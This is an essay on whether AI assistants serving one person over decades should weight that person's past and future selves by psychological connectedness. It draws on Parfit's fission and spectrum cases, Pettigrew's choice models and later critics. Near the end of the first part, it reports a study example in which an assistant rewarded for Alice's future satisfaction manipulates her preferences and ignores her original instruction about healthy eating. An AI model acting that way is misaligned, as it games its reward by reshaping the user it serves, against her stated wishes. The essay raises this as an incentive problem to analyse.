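# Weighting a person's past and future selves by psychological connectedness in AI alignment

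## What does weighting a person's selves by connectedness mean?

Weighting a person's selves by psychological connectedness is a proposed rule for AI assistants that serve one person over a long time. People change, so an assistant that acts for someone across ten or thirty years has to follow some policy on how to prioritize the wishes and the good of their past, present and future selves. Under the proposal, all of these selves count, and an earlier or later self counts for more the more it shares with a chosen self (usually the present one) in memories, aims, beliefs and character. The proposal applies an idea from the philosophy of personal identity to a problem in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people want them to.

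Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give an example of the problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Alice has health trouble and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better. She tells it to refuse any future request she makes for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard her earlier instructions and help her order fast food. Should the assistant refuse? They observe that existing alignment methods represent a person's preferences as a single reward function that never changes, so these methods cannot represent the conflict between Alice's earlier and later preferences.

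One could reply that there is only one Alice, so the assistant should follow her latest instruction. That is probably right most of the time for a takeaway dinner. It is less obviously right if she gave the first instruction after a heart attack and the second at midnight after a bad day. The rule also doesn't help the assistant plan for a future Alice who has not yet given any instructions.

### Stages, identity and connectedness

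Alice is the *principal*, the person on whose behalf the assistant acts. The Alice who asked for help and the Alice who wants a burger are two *stages*, or selves. A stage is a person as they are during one stretch of life, with the memories, values and traits they have then. The two stages are related by *strict identity*, the all-or-nothing relation of being the same person at two times. A person can change a great deal and still be strictly identical to their earlier self. In *Can you be selfish without a self?*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, Moore and Gottlieb give the example of a lecturer who converts to Catholicism between two classes. At the next class, the students see the same person, though a different sort of person. Strict identity holds equally between Alice today and every other stage of her life, so it gives an assistant no reason to rank one stage above another.

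In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) defended *reductionism*, a view of identity that allows a person's selves to be ranked. It holds that a person's persistence consists only in physical and psychological facts, with no further fact about identity. A club might stop meeting, and some years later a few of its members might start meeting again under the old name and rules. If no rule of the club covers the case, there may be no answer to whether it is the same club, yet anyone who knows who met, when and under what rules knows everything there is to know. Parfit thought persons were like this, partly because of imagined cases in which one person divides into two.

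*Psychological connectedness* consists of direct psychological links between a person at two different times. These links include a memory of an earlier experience, the connection between an intention and the later act that carries it out, and a belief, desire or trait that persists. Connectedness comes in degrees, because there might be several thousand of these links between a person today and the same person yesterday or, in some strange case, only one.

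Parfit also defined how many links are enough. Two stages are *strongly connected* if the number of direct links between them is at least half the number that hold, over every day, in the lives of nearly every actual person. If 4,000 links held over an ordinary day (an invented figure), the threshold would be 2,000.

*Psychological continuity* is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness. Alice at 60 may remember little of what she did at 30 and may want quite different things. But each day she was strongly connected to herself the day before, so at 60 she is still psychologically continuous with herself at 30. Continuity is transitive, meaning that if A is continuous with B and B with C, then A is continuous with C. A criterion of identity must also be transitive, so Parfit could use continuity in one but not strong connectedness, which isn't transitive. He calls connectedness and/or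 continuity, with the right kind of cause, *Relation R*.

Counting psychological connections gives only a rough measure of connectedness. Parfit suggested that some connections might deserve more weight than others, for instance because they are more distinctive. Knowing how to speak or swim persists for decades, but nearly everyone can speak and many can swim, so these abilities do little to connect Alice at 60 to Alice at 30 in particular. There is also no fact about where one stage of a person's life ends and the next begins. Parfit let speakers choose where to draw the line, typically after a marked change of character, ideals or way of life.

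### The formula

With these terms in hand the proposal fits on one line. For each option open to the assistant:

**score = the sum, over all stages s, of c(r, s) × u(s)**

Here r is the *reference stage*, the stage from which the assistant measures the others' connectedness. The *connectedness weight* c(r, s) runs from 0, for a stage that shares nothing with r, to 1, for r itself. The term u(s) is the option's value for stage s. The assistant picks the option with the highest score. In what follows, r is the present stage, which is the natural first choice but not the only possible one.

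In *Rationality and Future Discounting*, Ahmed (2018) illustrates the weights with numbers while arguing against the idea. A later self's well-being is weighted by the proportion of the person's present mental states that are still directly linked to that self. If that proportion is 50% after one year and 10% after five, a unit of well-being five years away counts for 0.1 of a unit today, or 0.2 of a unit one year away. The discount rate depends on the loss of psychological links rather than on time itself, so someone who changed very little in five years would discount those years very little.

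A formula based only on connectedness omits two things Parfit included. He held that continuity also matters, and because continuity does not fade, a distant self with almost no direct links to the present one might still deserve some minimum weight. He also held that the value to him of his relation to a later person would depend partly on what that person was like. If hypnosis rid him of laziness, a fear of flying and a nicotine addiction, he would have fewer links to the man who woke up, but he would welcome the change. The formula would lower the later man's weight for these improvements just as it would for a deterioration.

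Two simpler policies are special cases. An assistant that serves only the present self sets c = 1 for the reference stage and c = 0 for every other stage. An assistant that treats all stages alike sets c = 1 for all of them. *Eigenism* (Hendrycks, 2026) uses a sum of the same form, but to determine what an agent (primarily an AI) should itself care about. That sum runs over all beings. It gives egoism if all the weight is on the agent, and utilitarianism if every being has equal weight. Within one life, the first case corresponds to living for the moment and the second to complete impartiality between one's own ages.

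How much hangs on the choice is easiest to see in a case with numbers. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, a book-length treatment of decisions by people whose values will shift, describes Aneri, who can train as a police officer or take a job as a conservation officer. At present she would rate police work at 3 and conservation at 5. Police training would probably change her, since people's values tend to drift towards their jobs, and once changed she would rate police work at 10. If she took the conservation job her values would stay put and she would go on rating it at 5. Leaving her past selves aside, the totals come out as follows:

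| Weight on the later self | Police officer | Conservation officer | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (present self only) | 3 | 5 | Conservation |
| 0.3 | 6 | 6.5 | Conservation |
| 0.5 | 8 | 7.5 | Police |
| 1 (equal weight) | 13 | 10 | Police |

The answer changes at a weight of 0.4, so an assistant advising Aneri would need to know more than that her later self counts "somewhat".

The table gives the later self the same weight whichever job Aneri takes, a simplification Pettigrew also makes. That is doubtful here because police training would change her values. The police officer would presumably share less with today's Aneri than the conservation officer would. If the police officer has a weight of 0.5 and the conservation officer 0.8, the plain sum favours conservation by 9 to 8. In Pettigrew's own version, the weights for each possible future must add up to 1, and rescaling them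 this way makes police work win by about 5.3 to 5. So when the numbers are positive, the plain sum gives a bonus to futures in which she changes less, and a designer would have to decide whether they want that.

Pettigrew treats connectedness as one consideration among others that can justify unequal weights. Equal weighting is appealing because it favours no self. The objection is that it alienates people from their own decisions, because someone who shares few memories and hardly any values with their self fifty years from now would have to choose as though that self's outlook were their own.

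An AI system weights a person's selves even if nobody chooses the weights. As *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out, a system that learns only from a user's past preferences gives past selves all the weight and future selves none.

### Whose good, or whose values?

"What the option is worth for stage s" can mean two things. Under *welfare weighting*, u(s) is how well things go for the person during that stage, in respects such as health, comfort and enjoyment. Under *value weighting*, u(s) is how highly the person at that stage would rate the option as a whole, including its effects on other stages and on other people. Aneri's numbers are of the second kind.

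Another of Pettigrew's characters, Fernando, can sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to effective charities once he retires. He approves of this now but expects that in retirement he will want the money to go to his children. In a slightly altered version of the story, with invented numbers, the retired Fernando would also be less comfortable day to day. Signing doesn't change the present Fernando's well-being, but it lowers the retired Fernando's by 5 units. Based on their values, the present Fernando rates signing at +6 and the retired one rates it at −5. Not signing is 0 for both selves, in both well-being and values. The retired Fernando has a connectedness weight of 0.4.

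Welfare weighting gives 0 + 0.4 × (−5) = −2, so the assistant should advise against signing. Value weighting gives 6 + 0.4 × (−5) = +4, so it should help him sign. With these figures, the two readings give opposite recommendations at every weight above zero, so measuring connectedness better would not resolve the conflict. An engineer who wrote "weight the user's future self by connectedness" into a specification would have left open the main decision, which is whether to weight welfare or values.

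Both readings have been defended or at least used. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) lists the trade-off between a user's present and future selves among the dilemmas that AI companions raise, and includes the question of how to discount present against long-term well-being, which is about welfare. Parfit's argument about caring less for one's further future is likewise mostly about pains and pleasures. Pettigrew holds that if the argument works for goods, it also supports giving less weight to a distant self's values. That may be right, but it is an extra step. People often care less about strangers' pain, for example, without giving strangers' votes less weight.

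The two kinds of weighting also treat Alice's case differently. Welfare weighting leaves out the Alice who gave the original instruction, because she has no further meals to enjoy or regret, and compares only tonight's pleasure with the health of later Alices. Under value weighting, her instruction still counts. If only a few weeks have passed, it counts nearly as much as the new one, because someone who changes her mind about fast food keeps almost all her other psychological links to her earlier self.

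Value weighting has technical problems that welfare weighting avoids. One is that the result can depend on how the designer divides a life into stages. If the designer splits Alice's forties into two stages, welfare weighting divides that decade's well-being between them, and the total hardly changes. Under value weighting, each stage rates the whole option, so the split gives her forties two votes instead of one unless the designer also weights each stage by its length.

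Another problem is double counting, because present Alice's opinion of an option may already include some concern for what later Alice will think of it. Carroll and colleagues raise this objection to Pettigrew's scheme. They doubt that a person's current values can be cleanly separated from the weight the person currently gives to their other selves. Pettigrew's later work distinguishes *local* utilities, which record a person's values at one time, from *global* ones, which already mix in other times. The u(s) in the formula has to be local, but it is less clear whether anyone can extract a purely local utility from what people say and do.

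### What the proposal needs

An assistant would have good reason to follow the formula only if strict identity matters less than most people suppose and connectedness matters in proportion to its degree. Even then, Parfit concluded only that it is not irrational for a person to care less about a future to which they are weakly connected. That does not by itself justify a rule for how someone else should treat that person.

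Each stage's u(s) would also have to be on a common scale. Pettigrew compares adding up numbers from different scales to averaging temperatures when some are in Celsius and others in Fahrenheit. The weights would also have to be consistent over time, since the present self they are measured from keeps changing. An assistant that recalculates the weights at each decision may undo this year what it arranged last year, and Carroll and colleagues suspect that this could happen even with weights that look reasonable each time.

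Someone also has to measure c. Ahmed follows Parfit in assuming that the links can somehow be counted, which is reasonable in a philosophical argument. An assistant would have to work from messages, purchases and calendar entries, which reveal something about a person's aims and habits but much less about what they remember.

Finally, the assistant's incentives would have to be tolerable. Both c and u depend partly on what the assistant does, so it might raise its score by changing Alice instead of helping her. Carroll and colleagues, whose mathematical models let an AI system influence preferences, continue her story with an example of this problem. Her assistant was trained with rewards for her future satisfaction. It learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfied her more than nagging her about vegetables, so it ignored her original request and supported her eating fast food,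 and she ended up truly satisfied.

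## Why think that identity is not what matters?

People have a special concern for their own futures. News that someone will be in agony tomorrow is frightening, rather than just sad, if that person is you. When Parfit asks what "matters", he is asking which relation to a future person justifies this concern. Most people would say strict identity, meaning that the pain frightens you because it will be yours. Parfit's answer is Relation R. He argues for it mainly with imagined cases, three of which each support a different conclusion.

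### Fission

The fission case starts from two claims that most people accept. If surgeons moved someone's whole brain into a new body, the person would go with the brain. And people have survived losing the use of one hemisphere to a stroke or an injury. So a person could presumably survive if surgeons transplanted one hemisphere and destroyed the other.

Parfit then imagines a patient who is an identical triplet. The patient's body is dying, and so are his brothers' brains. Each hemisphere of the patient's brain can support his whole mind, and surgeons put one into each brother's body. Two men wake up, Lefty and Righty. Each has the patient's character, seems to remember his life and believes that he is the patient.

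After the division, the patient could be both men, only one of them, or neither. If he is both, Lefty and Righty could forget each other's faces and meet years later for a game of tennis, and one man would be playing against himself. If he is only one of them, something must make him that one, but they have equal claims. Parfit accepts that he is neither as the best description, because one person cannot be identical with two different people. Yet the patient would have survived if only Lefty's transplant had worked, so his relation to Lefty contains everything that survival needs, and Righty's recovery takes nothing away from that relation. Parfit compares a patient who regards division as death to someone who regards a drug that would double their years of life as death.

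Parfit also gives the argument as a formula, PI = R + U. PI is personal identity, R is Relation R, and U is uniqueness, the fact that R holds between the patient and only one future person. If R had no value without U, a successful operation in the next room could destroy the value of the patient's relation to Lefty without changing that relation. Parfit finds this implausible because he thinks the relation's intrinsic nature must matter most. He allows that U may have a small value, positive or negative. Lefty and Righty might both want to write the same book and live with the same woman, which would be awkward. Or one could become a novelist and the other a philosopher, which would suit a patient who had wanted both careers.

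The argument depends heavily on the premise about intrinsic nature, which is not true of everything. A winning lottery ticket is worth half as much if there is a second one, because the winners share the prize. But Lefty still gets forty years of life if Righty gets forty too. So the premise seems right for most of what people want from a future.

The operation will probably remain impossible, because surgeons could not divide the lower brain without damaging it. Parfit replies that the only part of the story that might have been deeply impossible, the division of one person's consciousness into two streams, has already happened. After surgeons cut the fibres between the hemispheres of some epileptic patients, tests revealed two streams, each unaware of what was in the other.

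If the argument works, identity can fail while nearly everything worth caring about remains. It does not show that identity is ever vague.

### The Combined Spectrum

To argue from vagueness, Parfit imagines a long range of possible operations on himself. In the first, surgeons replace nothing. In the next, they replace a few of his cells with slightly different ones, and the person who wakes up has lost some of his memories, has a few apparent memories of Greta Garbo's life and enjoys acting. In each later operation, they replace a few more cells than in the one before. In the last, scientists destroy his brain and body and build a replica of Garbo, as she was at 30, out of new matter.

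Mind and body change together because, if only the mind changed, one could insist that whoever has this brain is still Parfit, and if surgeons used exact duplicates of his cells, one could insist that whoever has this mind is still Parfit. Neither reply works for Garbo's replica, who has no connection with him. So either there is a sharp line somewhere in the range, where replacing a few more cells makes the difference between life and death, or "Would it be me?" has no answer in the middle cases. A sharp line is hard to believe in, because the operations on either side of it would be almost the same. We couldn't find it by experiment either, since a patient who wakes up convinced that he is Parfit might be wrong.

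Parfit concludes that a person's identity can be indeterminate, like that of the club that starts meeting again. In a later essay, *The Unimportance of Identity*, he compares deciding anyway whether someone is the same person to learning that several trees growing together on a hill count as a copse. Someone who already knew about the trees learns only about the word "copse", not about the hill.

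We could settle the indeterminacy by stipulating a line, say where half the cells are replaced. But then the difference between surviving an operation that replaces 49% of them and dying in one that replaces 51% would come from our choice of words, and it would be irrational to welcome one operation and dread the other on that basis.

*The Further Fact View of Personal Identity*, a defence of non-reductionism, argues that a sharp line between surviving and not surviving is plausible, and that imagining fission from the inside supports the view that there is a further fact about who survives. This position is consistent, and Parfit agrees that people might have been indivisible souls, in which case replacing some critical group of cells might have wiped out a person's whole psychology at once. But the evidence is that psychology depends on the brain and can fade gradually. A non-reductionist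 can still posit a soul that leaves without any detectable effect, but then nobody would have evidence that they still had the same soul as before.

### The Branch-Line case

Lefty and Righty each have half of the original brain, so fission can't show that psychological links matter without physical ones. In the Branch-Line case there is no physical continuity. A scanner on Earth records the state of every cell in Parfit's body, and a machine on Mars builds a replica. In a simpler version, the scanner destroys the original, and many readers think of the process as a way of travelling. In the Branch-Line case, the scanner leaves Parfit alive but damages his heart, so he has a few days to live. He talks over a video link to the replica, who promises to care for his children and finish his book. They seem to be two people, because if you pinch one, the other feels nothing.

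Parfit claims that this prospect is about as good as ordinary survival, and he defends the claim by comparing its two odd features to other cases. The first is that the dying man's last thoughts will be lost, because the replica continues the man who pressed the button that morning. Certain sleeping pills have a similar effect. Someone who takes one stays awake for an hour but later remembers nothing of the second half. Parfit once found a letter under his razor that he had written to himself during such a half-hour. The second odd feature is that the two lives overlap. Parfit compares this to an imagined physics exam in which he splits his mind for ten minutes, tries a different method in each half, and then reunites it.

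The comparisons are imperfect because the exam candidate's mind reunites and the sleeper wakes up in the morning, but nothing on the branch line continues after the heart stops. Parfit admits that this is one of the cases where his view is hardest to believe. He also limits his claim to short overlaps, because a replica who had lived his own life for forty years would be much less of a substitute for survival.

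The comparisons rest on a general argument about causes. Artificial eyes that gave a blind person normal visual experiences would be as good as natural ones, so Relation R should be as good when a machine produces it. If that is right, R justifies special concern whatever its cause. Someone could accept Parfit's view of fission and still reject this argument, arguing that the patient turns into Lefty and Righty, whereas a replica merely replaces him. An assistant that serves one living person can leave this question open, because all the stages of that person's life share a brain.

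### Lewis's overlapping persons

The philosopher David Lewis tried to show that we don't have to choose between identity and Relation R. On his account, Lefty and Righty were two people all along, and they shared their stages before the operation, as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. Nobody stops existing in the division, and whenever R links two stages, at least one person has both.

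Parfit replied in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters* (1976) that this is not enough. To adapt his argument, suppose that Lefty dies soon after the operation and Righty lives for forty years. Before the operation, Lefty's present stage is also Righty's, and R links it to all of Righty's later stages. So if R is what matters in survival, Lefty has forty years of what matters ahead of him, but if identity is what matters, he has almost none, because those years belong to Righty. Lewis had shown only that any two stages linked by R belong to some one person. He needed to show that every stage linked by R to a stage of Lefty's belongs to *Lefty*, which is false on his own account.

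This seems decisive against the claim that the two answers always agree, but it doesn't settle which one to give up. Lewis wrote that he would side with common sense if they conflicted, and Parfit was equally sure of the opposite.

### Johnston's objection

Mark Johnston, another critic, thinks that fission teaches us little about ordinary lives. *Johnston on Fission* (Garrett, 2004) sets out his argument. Everyday thinking about persons rests on several assumptions that cannot all be true of fission, and each solution drops one. Lewis drops the assumption that two people cannot be in exactly the same place. Believers in souls drop the assumption that people are wholly material. Parfit drops the assumption that whether the patient is Lefty depends only on the patient and Lefty, since on his view it also depends on whether Righty's transplant works. Johnston sees no reason to drop one assumption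 rather than another, so he holds that there is no fact about whether the patient is Lefty.

Johnston agrees with Parfit about how the patient should feel. He would make no significant sacrifice to have someone sabotage one of the two transplants, even though he would definitely survive only if that happened. But he regards this as a reasonable extension of self-concern to a bizarre case. Ordinary self-concern presupposes that exactly one future person will continue one's life, and that there is a definite answer about who it is. Fission violates both presuppositions, so the patient's attitude doesn't show that identity is unimportant in ordinary cases. Similarly, a town that settles a tied election by tossing a coin hasn't shown that votes don't matter in other elections.

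Garrett objects that Johnston gives no argument that self-concern presupposes having a single continuer. People who care about themselves might just happen to have only one. Garrett also doubts that identity is indeterminate in fission, because indeterminacy typically arises when something is missing, and in fission everything is present twice. Suppose that Righty gets nearly all of the patient's psychology and Lefty wakes up with the mind of a four-year-old. Then the patient is clearly Righty. But if Righty's transplant had failed, the patient would have been Lefty, so identity depends on what happens to somebody else even where nothing is indeterminate.

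These are good objections to Johnston's account of fission, but they don't establish the generalisation Parfit needs. Special concern can be reasonable without identity, but identity might still be a reason for concern wherever it holds. It holds throughout the life of Alice, the user who changed her mind about fast food. If Johnston is right, Alice in thirty years will still be Alice, and her reason to care now about her future self need not weaken as the psychological connections between them do.

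Parfit and Johnston also argue in different directions, as Kowalczyk (2022) explains in *Johnston versus Johnston*. Parfit argues "from below" that identity consists in R plus some other facts, such as a normal cause, and since those other facts hardly matter in themselves, identity cannot matter much either. Johnston argues "from above" that keeping the same brain matters because survival requires it. He has a point, because most things that matter consist of microscopic events that don't seem to matter in themselves, so if arguing from below always worked, it would show that nothing matters. In Kowalczyk's example, if pain turned out to be the firing of one type of nerve fibre, and a similar type differed only in its coating, we would conclude that the coating mattered after all. Johnston (1992), in *Reasons and Reductionism*, wrote that when our practical concerns survive criticism, the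 boundaries they mark "are as 'deep' as anything ever gets".

Parfit could answer with the copse example. Someone who discovers which nerve fibres produce pain has learned something about the world. But if two people agree about Lefty's brain, memories and aims, and disagree only about whether he is the patient, Parfit thinks they are disagreeing about a word. It is hard to see why anyone should make a large sacrifice over that. This answer works only if reductionism is true, so it won't persuade a non-reductionist.

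Johnston also doubts the method of arguing from imagined cases. Quoted in the magazine The ORB, he says that people apply the concept of a person using generalisations that suit ordinary cases, rather than necessary and sufficient conditions. If he is right, an intuition about teletransportation is poor evidence about what identity is. Parfit partly agrees. He uses such cases to find out what people believe about themselves, and then argues that some of those beliefs are false.

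### Biological views and pluralism

The biological view, or animalism, rejects the first step of the fission argument, but it doesn't help those who think that identity is what matters. On this view, a human person is a human organism and lasts as long as the organism does, so transplanting a hemisphere would no more move the person than transplanting a kidney would. This fits the way many families treat a relative in a persistent vegetative state as still there. But suppose that a single transplant works and, as animalism implies, the patient stays behind in his dying body. If he should still care specially about the man who wakes up with his mind, then what matters can be present without identity, even when no one divides.

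Ordinary people seem to treat psychological connections as important in some judgments about the self but not in others. Register reviews the experiments in *Does cognitive psychology imply pluralism about the self?* In one study by Nichols and Bruno, 72% of participants agreed that a man would feel pain inflicted after a procedure had wiped his mind. In another, over 80% rejected the statement that a future person could be them without having any of their memories. Tierney and colleagues found a similar split in practical judgments. People thought they deserved less punishment for past cheating if they had little in common with the self who cheated, but they expected a future root canal to be just as bad however much they had changed by then.

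Pluralists, including Shoemaker and Tierney, conclude that no single relation fills every role we give to identity. In their view, psychological links might be the basis of responsibility and compensation, while bodily continuity or a continuing point of view is the basis of survival and of anticipating pain. Register thinks the evidence does not fit this division neatly. Participants were more willing to say that a man had survived a brain transplant than a memory download, so the body affected even their supposedly psychological judgments. And when researchers first explained the difference between being very similar and being the same person, loss of memories had no significant effect on the answers. Register proposes that we have a single concept of the self with several parts, and that different questions bring different parts to mind.

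These studies describe what people think, and people may be wrong. But if they are right to treat punishment and pain differently, using a single connectedness weight for all purposes would be a mistake, however many concepts of the self there are. An assistant might then give a much-changed future self full weight when arranging dental treatment, but less when deciding how far an old promise binds that self.

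### Why fission does not give graded weights

Suppose that all these replies fail and Parfit is right about fission. The connectedness weights still don't follow. When Lefty wakes up, he has all of the patient's memories, aims and traits, and an unbroken chain of strong connectedness links him to the patient. Connectedness and continuity are both complete, so the case cannot show which of them justifies the concern. The choice makes a difference later, because only connectedness fades. With Ahmed's illustrative figures, the weights would be:

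| Future person | Weight if only connectedness matters | Weight if only continuity matters |
|---|---|---|
| Lefty, on waking | 1 | 1 |
| The same person in one year | 0.5 | 1 |
| The same person in five years | 0.1 | 1 |

Both columns fit what Parfit says about fission, but the right-hand one treats all of a person's future selves alike. The Combined Spectrum involves degrees, but memories and brain cells disappear together in it, so it can't show which loss should reduce concern.

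Parfit therefore needed a separate argument for connectedness. He imagines people who reproduce by dividing, starting with Eve. Eve is fully connected to the two people she divides into. She is also continuous with Quinquagesima, the fiftieth person down the line, who shares none of her distinctive memories or aims. If only continuity mattered, Eve's relation to Quinquagesima would be as good as her relation to her immediate successors. Most people would also mind a great deal if they lost every memory of their past life, or stopped loving everyone they now love, even if each day was strongly connected to the next. If only continuity mattered, this shouldn't trouble them. Parfit concluded that connectedness matters too, though he knew of no argument that either relation matters more.

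This argument establishes that people have reason to want to keep their links, but not that they should care less about themselves once the links are gone. Someone who would hate to lose their memories might still want the person without them to be free of pain, just as much as they would if the memories remained. The participants in the root-canal study seemed to think about their own future pain this way.

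## Should a helper care less about a person's distant selves?

Someone who minds losing psychological links must still decide how much to care about the selves who will lack them. Parfit wrote that his concern for his future "may correspond to the degree of connectedness". The word "may" matters because he was arguing against the Self-interest Theory, which requires a rational person to care equally about every part of their future. He needed to show only that a rational person is permitted to care less about some parts.

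Parfit imagines a day of pain tomorrow and another in forty years. His two reasons for caring about his future are connectedness and continuity. Connectedness will be much weaker in forty years, so it can't be irrational for him to care less about the later pain. A defender of equal concern might reply that all the parts of his future are equally his. Parfit thought this was true but trivial. In one sense his cousins are as much his relatives as his children are, but that wouldn't entitle them to the same share of his estate.

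On this view, a person who cares equally about every age isn't making a mistake either. The proposal also needs a rule for the helper, and a person's permission to care less about their own distant selves doesn't automatically extend to anyone else. A man's right to give away his savings, for example, doesn't allow his bank to give them away for him.

### Why a helper has no tie to the near selves

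Alice at 35 is more connected to Alice at 36 than to Alice at 75. She has reason to favour her near selves because they share so much with the self who is choosing. Her assistant is not connected to any of them in this way, so it needs some other reason to favour her near selves when it chooses for her. Similarly, a man may leave more to his children than to his cousins, but this gives a food bank no reason to feed his children first.

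Parfit's remarks on third parties mostly support protecting the distant self. The main passages come soon after the discount argument, in the last section of chapter 14 of *Reasons and Persons* ("The Immorality of Imprudence") and the first section of chapter 15 ("Autonomy and Paternalism"). A boy starts smoking, knowing and hardly caring that he may suffer greatly for it fifty years later. Parfit has rejected the requirement of equal concern, so he can't call all such acts irrational. He instead calls great imprudence morally wrong. The boy regards the old man he will become somewhat as he regards his friends' aged parents, and it would be wrong to expose those parents to a risk of a painful early death. Parfit adds that future selves, like future generations, "have no vote", so their interests need protecting.

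In the paternalism passage, Parfit argues that if great imprudence is seriously wrong, other people have a stronger case for preventing it, even by coercion. His reason is that we have no general right to stop someone from acting irrationally, but we do think we may stop serious wrongdoing. He adds that two familiar objections keep their force. It is better for people to learn from their own mistakes, and outsiders find it harder to know that something is a mistake. The second applies especially to an assistant that sees only part of someone's life. Parfit's conclusion also concerns great harm done for no good reason, so it would not cover Alice's takeaway dinner.

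How much a third party may do also depends on why imprudence is wrong. Parfit suggested that it might be wrong because it increases total suffering, or because people have special obligations to their future selves, as they do to their children or patients. In their published exchange, *Summary of discussion*, Dennett (1982) held that imprudence is immoral to the extent that it burdens society. On Dennett's account, an assistant would have little moral reason to protect a smoker rich enough to pay for his own care, whereas the smoker's wealth would make no difference if imprudence is wrong because it increases suffering.

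Parfit also discusses helping people who can't express any priorities. He says doctors treating an unconscious patient are right to choose the operation that causes the least total suffering, even if all of it falls in one period. It would be strange for them to choose a more painful course because the pain would come late in the patient's life.

Parfit considers whether to impose a hardship on a child for the sake of a greater benefit in adult life. A reductionist might say that the adult's benefit does not fully compensate the child, so it would have to be much greater than the hardship. This protects the near self through a rule of fairness between people, not by giving the distant self's good less weight. The same rule would equally protect an old woman from bearing burdens for the sake of her younger self's pleasures. Parfit thought that reductionism might also weaken such rules, which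 would leave a helper simply adding up benefits and burdens, still without giving distant selves a lower weight.

### Acting for someone, as a lawyer does

The argument for letting the permission transfer is that an agent should act on the priorities of the person they represent. If a client wants a quick settlement, a good lawyer doesn't hold out for more money just because the lawyer would prefer it. So if Alice may care less about her old age, an assistant acting for her may do so too, and refusing would impose someone else's view of her life on her. In *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, a long review of Parfit's book, Adams (1989) remarks that under ordinary morality, lawyers should advance a client's interests largely because they should keep faith with the client, and that they should also respect the client's autonomy. This supports the argument, since it means that a lawyer who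 wins a better result against the client's wishes has not clearly done better.

Suppose Alice, at 35, could cash in her pension and go sailing for five years, which would leave her poor at 75. Say this is worth +10 to her present self and −30 to her later self, whose connectedness weight is 0.2. Weighting welfare by connectedness gives 10 + 0.2 × (−30) = +4, so the assistant should cash in the pension. Equal weighting gives −20, so it should keep it. Neither calculation considers what Alice had asked for, which a lawyer would want to know.

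| Alice's instruction at 35 | Assistant that acts like a lawyer | Welfare weighted by connectedness | Welfare weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend the pension | Warns her, then helps | Spend | Keep |
| Protect her old age | Keeps it | Spend | Keep |
| None | Asks her | Spend | Keep |

The connectedness formula matches what the lawyer does only in the top row, and that match is a coincidence. The lawyer helps because Alice chose to spend the money, and would still help if she expected to change very little by 75. In the middle row, the assistant would follow the formula and spend a pension that Alice wants to keep. So the lawyer analogy supports using Alice's own weights, whatever they are. Connectedness could at most help the assistant guess those weights when it can't ask her.

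A client who doesn't care about his neighbour may refuse to lend him money, but his lawyer may not help him poison the neighbour's well. The less Alice at 35 has in common with Alice at 75, the more the older woman resembles the neighbour. So the weak connectedness that would justify a steep discount also makes it more doubtful that the assistant should help Alice empty her pension. But the money belongs to Alice at both ages, so it is hard to say whether emptying the pension is more like refusing a loan or poisoning a well.

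In *Utilitarianism and Interests*, Jeff McMahan gives a stronger argument, which doesn't depend on delegation. He holds that the strength of a person's present interest in a future good depends on the size of the good and on how closely the person is tied to the self who would enjoy it. (In his earlier work he called this a *time-relative interest*.) He also thinks that these interests affect other people's moral reasons, so third parties give less weight to a future when the person's ties to it are weak. A fetus that dies loses more years of life than a young adult who dies, but it has almost no psychological ties to the person who would have lived them. Its interest in living is therefore weak at most, which is part of McMahan's case that abortion is permissible.

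This reasoning doesn't apply well to old age. A fetus that dies never acquires any later interests, but Alice will probably reach 75 and will then have a strong interest in not being poor. McMahan accepts that later interests can count, and he uses them to explain why some prenatal injuries are wrong, although he thinks this explanation fails in many cases where the injury also shapes what the person comes to care about. He adds that the strength of someone's interest affects our reasons less when suffering is at stake than when benefits are. So a helper who followed McMahan might give less weight to luxuries for Alice at 75, but not much less to her pain.

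### Does concern have to fade with connectedness?

Adams reports that the philosopher Susan Wolf objected to proportional concern using the example of parents. Small children are only weakly connected to the adults they will become. If parents' love followed connectedness, they would love the child but hardly care about the future adult, so they would have little reason to discipline the child for the adult's sake. But parents discipline children for this reason all the time, and doing so seems to be part of loving them.

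Parfit replied to Wolf that an attitude isn't rational just because it has good effects. If people had to endure weekly ordeals, they might be better off not caring about anything that happens on a Tuesday, but this indifference would still be irrational. Max More (2014), in *The Diachronic Self, chapter 3*, part of a dissertation on personal identity, answers that the two attitudes are different. Someone who ignores Tuesdays overlooks a reason they ought to recognise, which is that pain hurts just as much on a Tuesday. No similar criticism applies to someone who cares about a distant self more than their connectedness would suggest. Insisting that she should care only as far as the later self resembles her assumes the conclusion. More seems right about this, and his view is compatible with the permission that Parfit defended.

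Adams regards his whole life as a project, which was his parents' project before it was his. This allows him to marry, take out a thirty-year mortgage or begin scholarly work that will take twenty years. His concern for his future doesn't vary with the ordinary loss of connectedness, though a radical enough loss might put a future self outside the project. He doesn't deny that other people may reasonably discount their future selves. If both attitudes are reasonable, two people who will change by the same amount could want opposite pension plans, and an assistant couldn't tell which plan each wanted by measuring their connectedness.

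The direction of change matters too. More asks readers to imagine two futures, several decades away, in which they keep 40% of their present attributes. In one, they have lost traits they dislike and gained abilities they wanted. In the other, their abilities have declined and they have acquired qualities that would now horrify them. He expects people to be much more willing to save for the improved self, because it is closer to their *ideal self*, the person they would like to be. A designer could give more weight to future selves that are closer to this ideal. That might describe people's wishes better, but it would be a bad rule for a helper, because it would direct money and care away from the self in decline, who is more likely to need them.

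Steuwer (2020) argues in *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters* that the phrase "what matters" conflates dreading a change with caring less about the person who has changed. Parents want their children to succeed, but they don't stop loving a child who fails. Someone who dreads Alzheimer's disease would be as horrified by the prospect of being tortured after developing it as by the prospect of being tortured while healthy. David Velleman, in *Persons in Prospect*, likewise suspects Parfit of confusing an interest in surviving with concern for the self who survives.

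Proportional concern also has strange implications for education. In another of Steuwer's examples, a young woman from a working-class family can foresee that university would change her a lot. If her concern should be proportional to connectedness, she should discount the benefits of going, because the woman who enjoyed them would have less in common with her. The philosopher David Shoemaker points out that people's intention to improve themselves connects them to the later self. Steuwer replies that some improvements are unintended. For example, having children may make people more responsible, even if they didn't have children for that reason.

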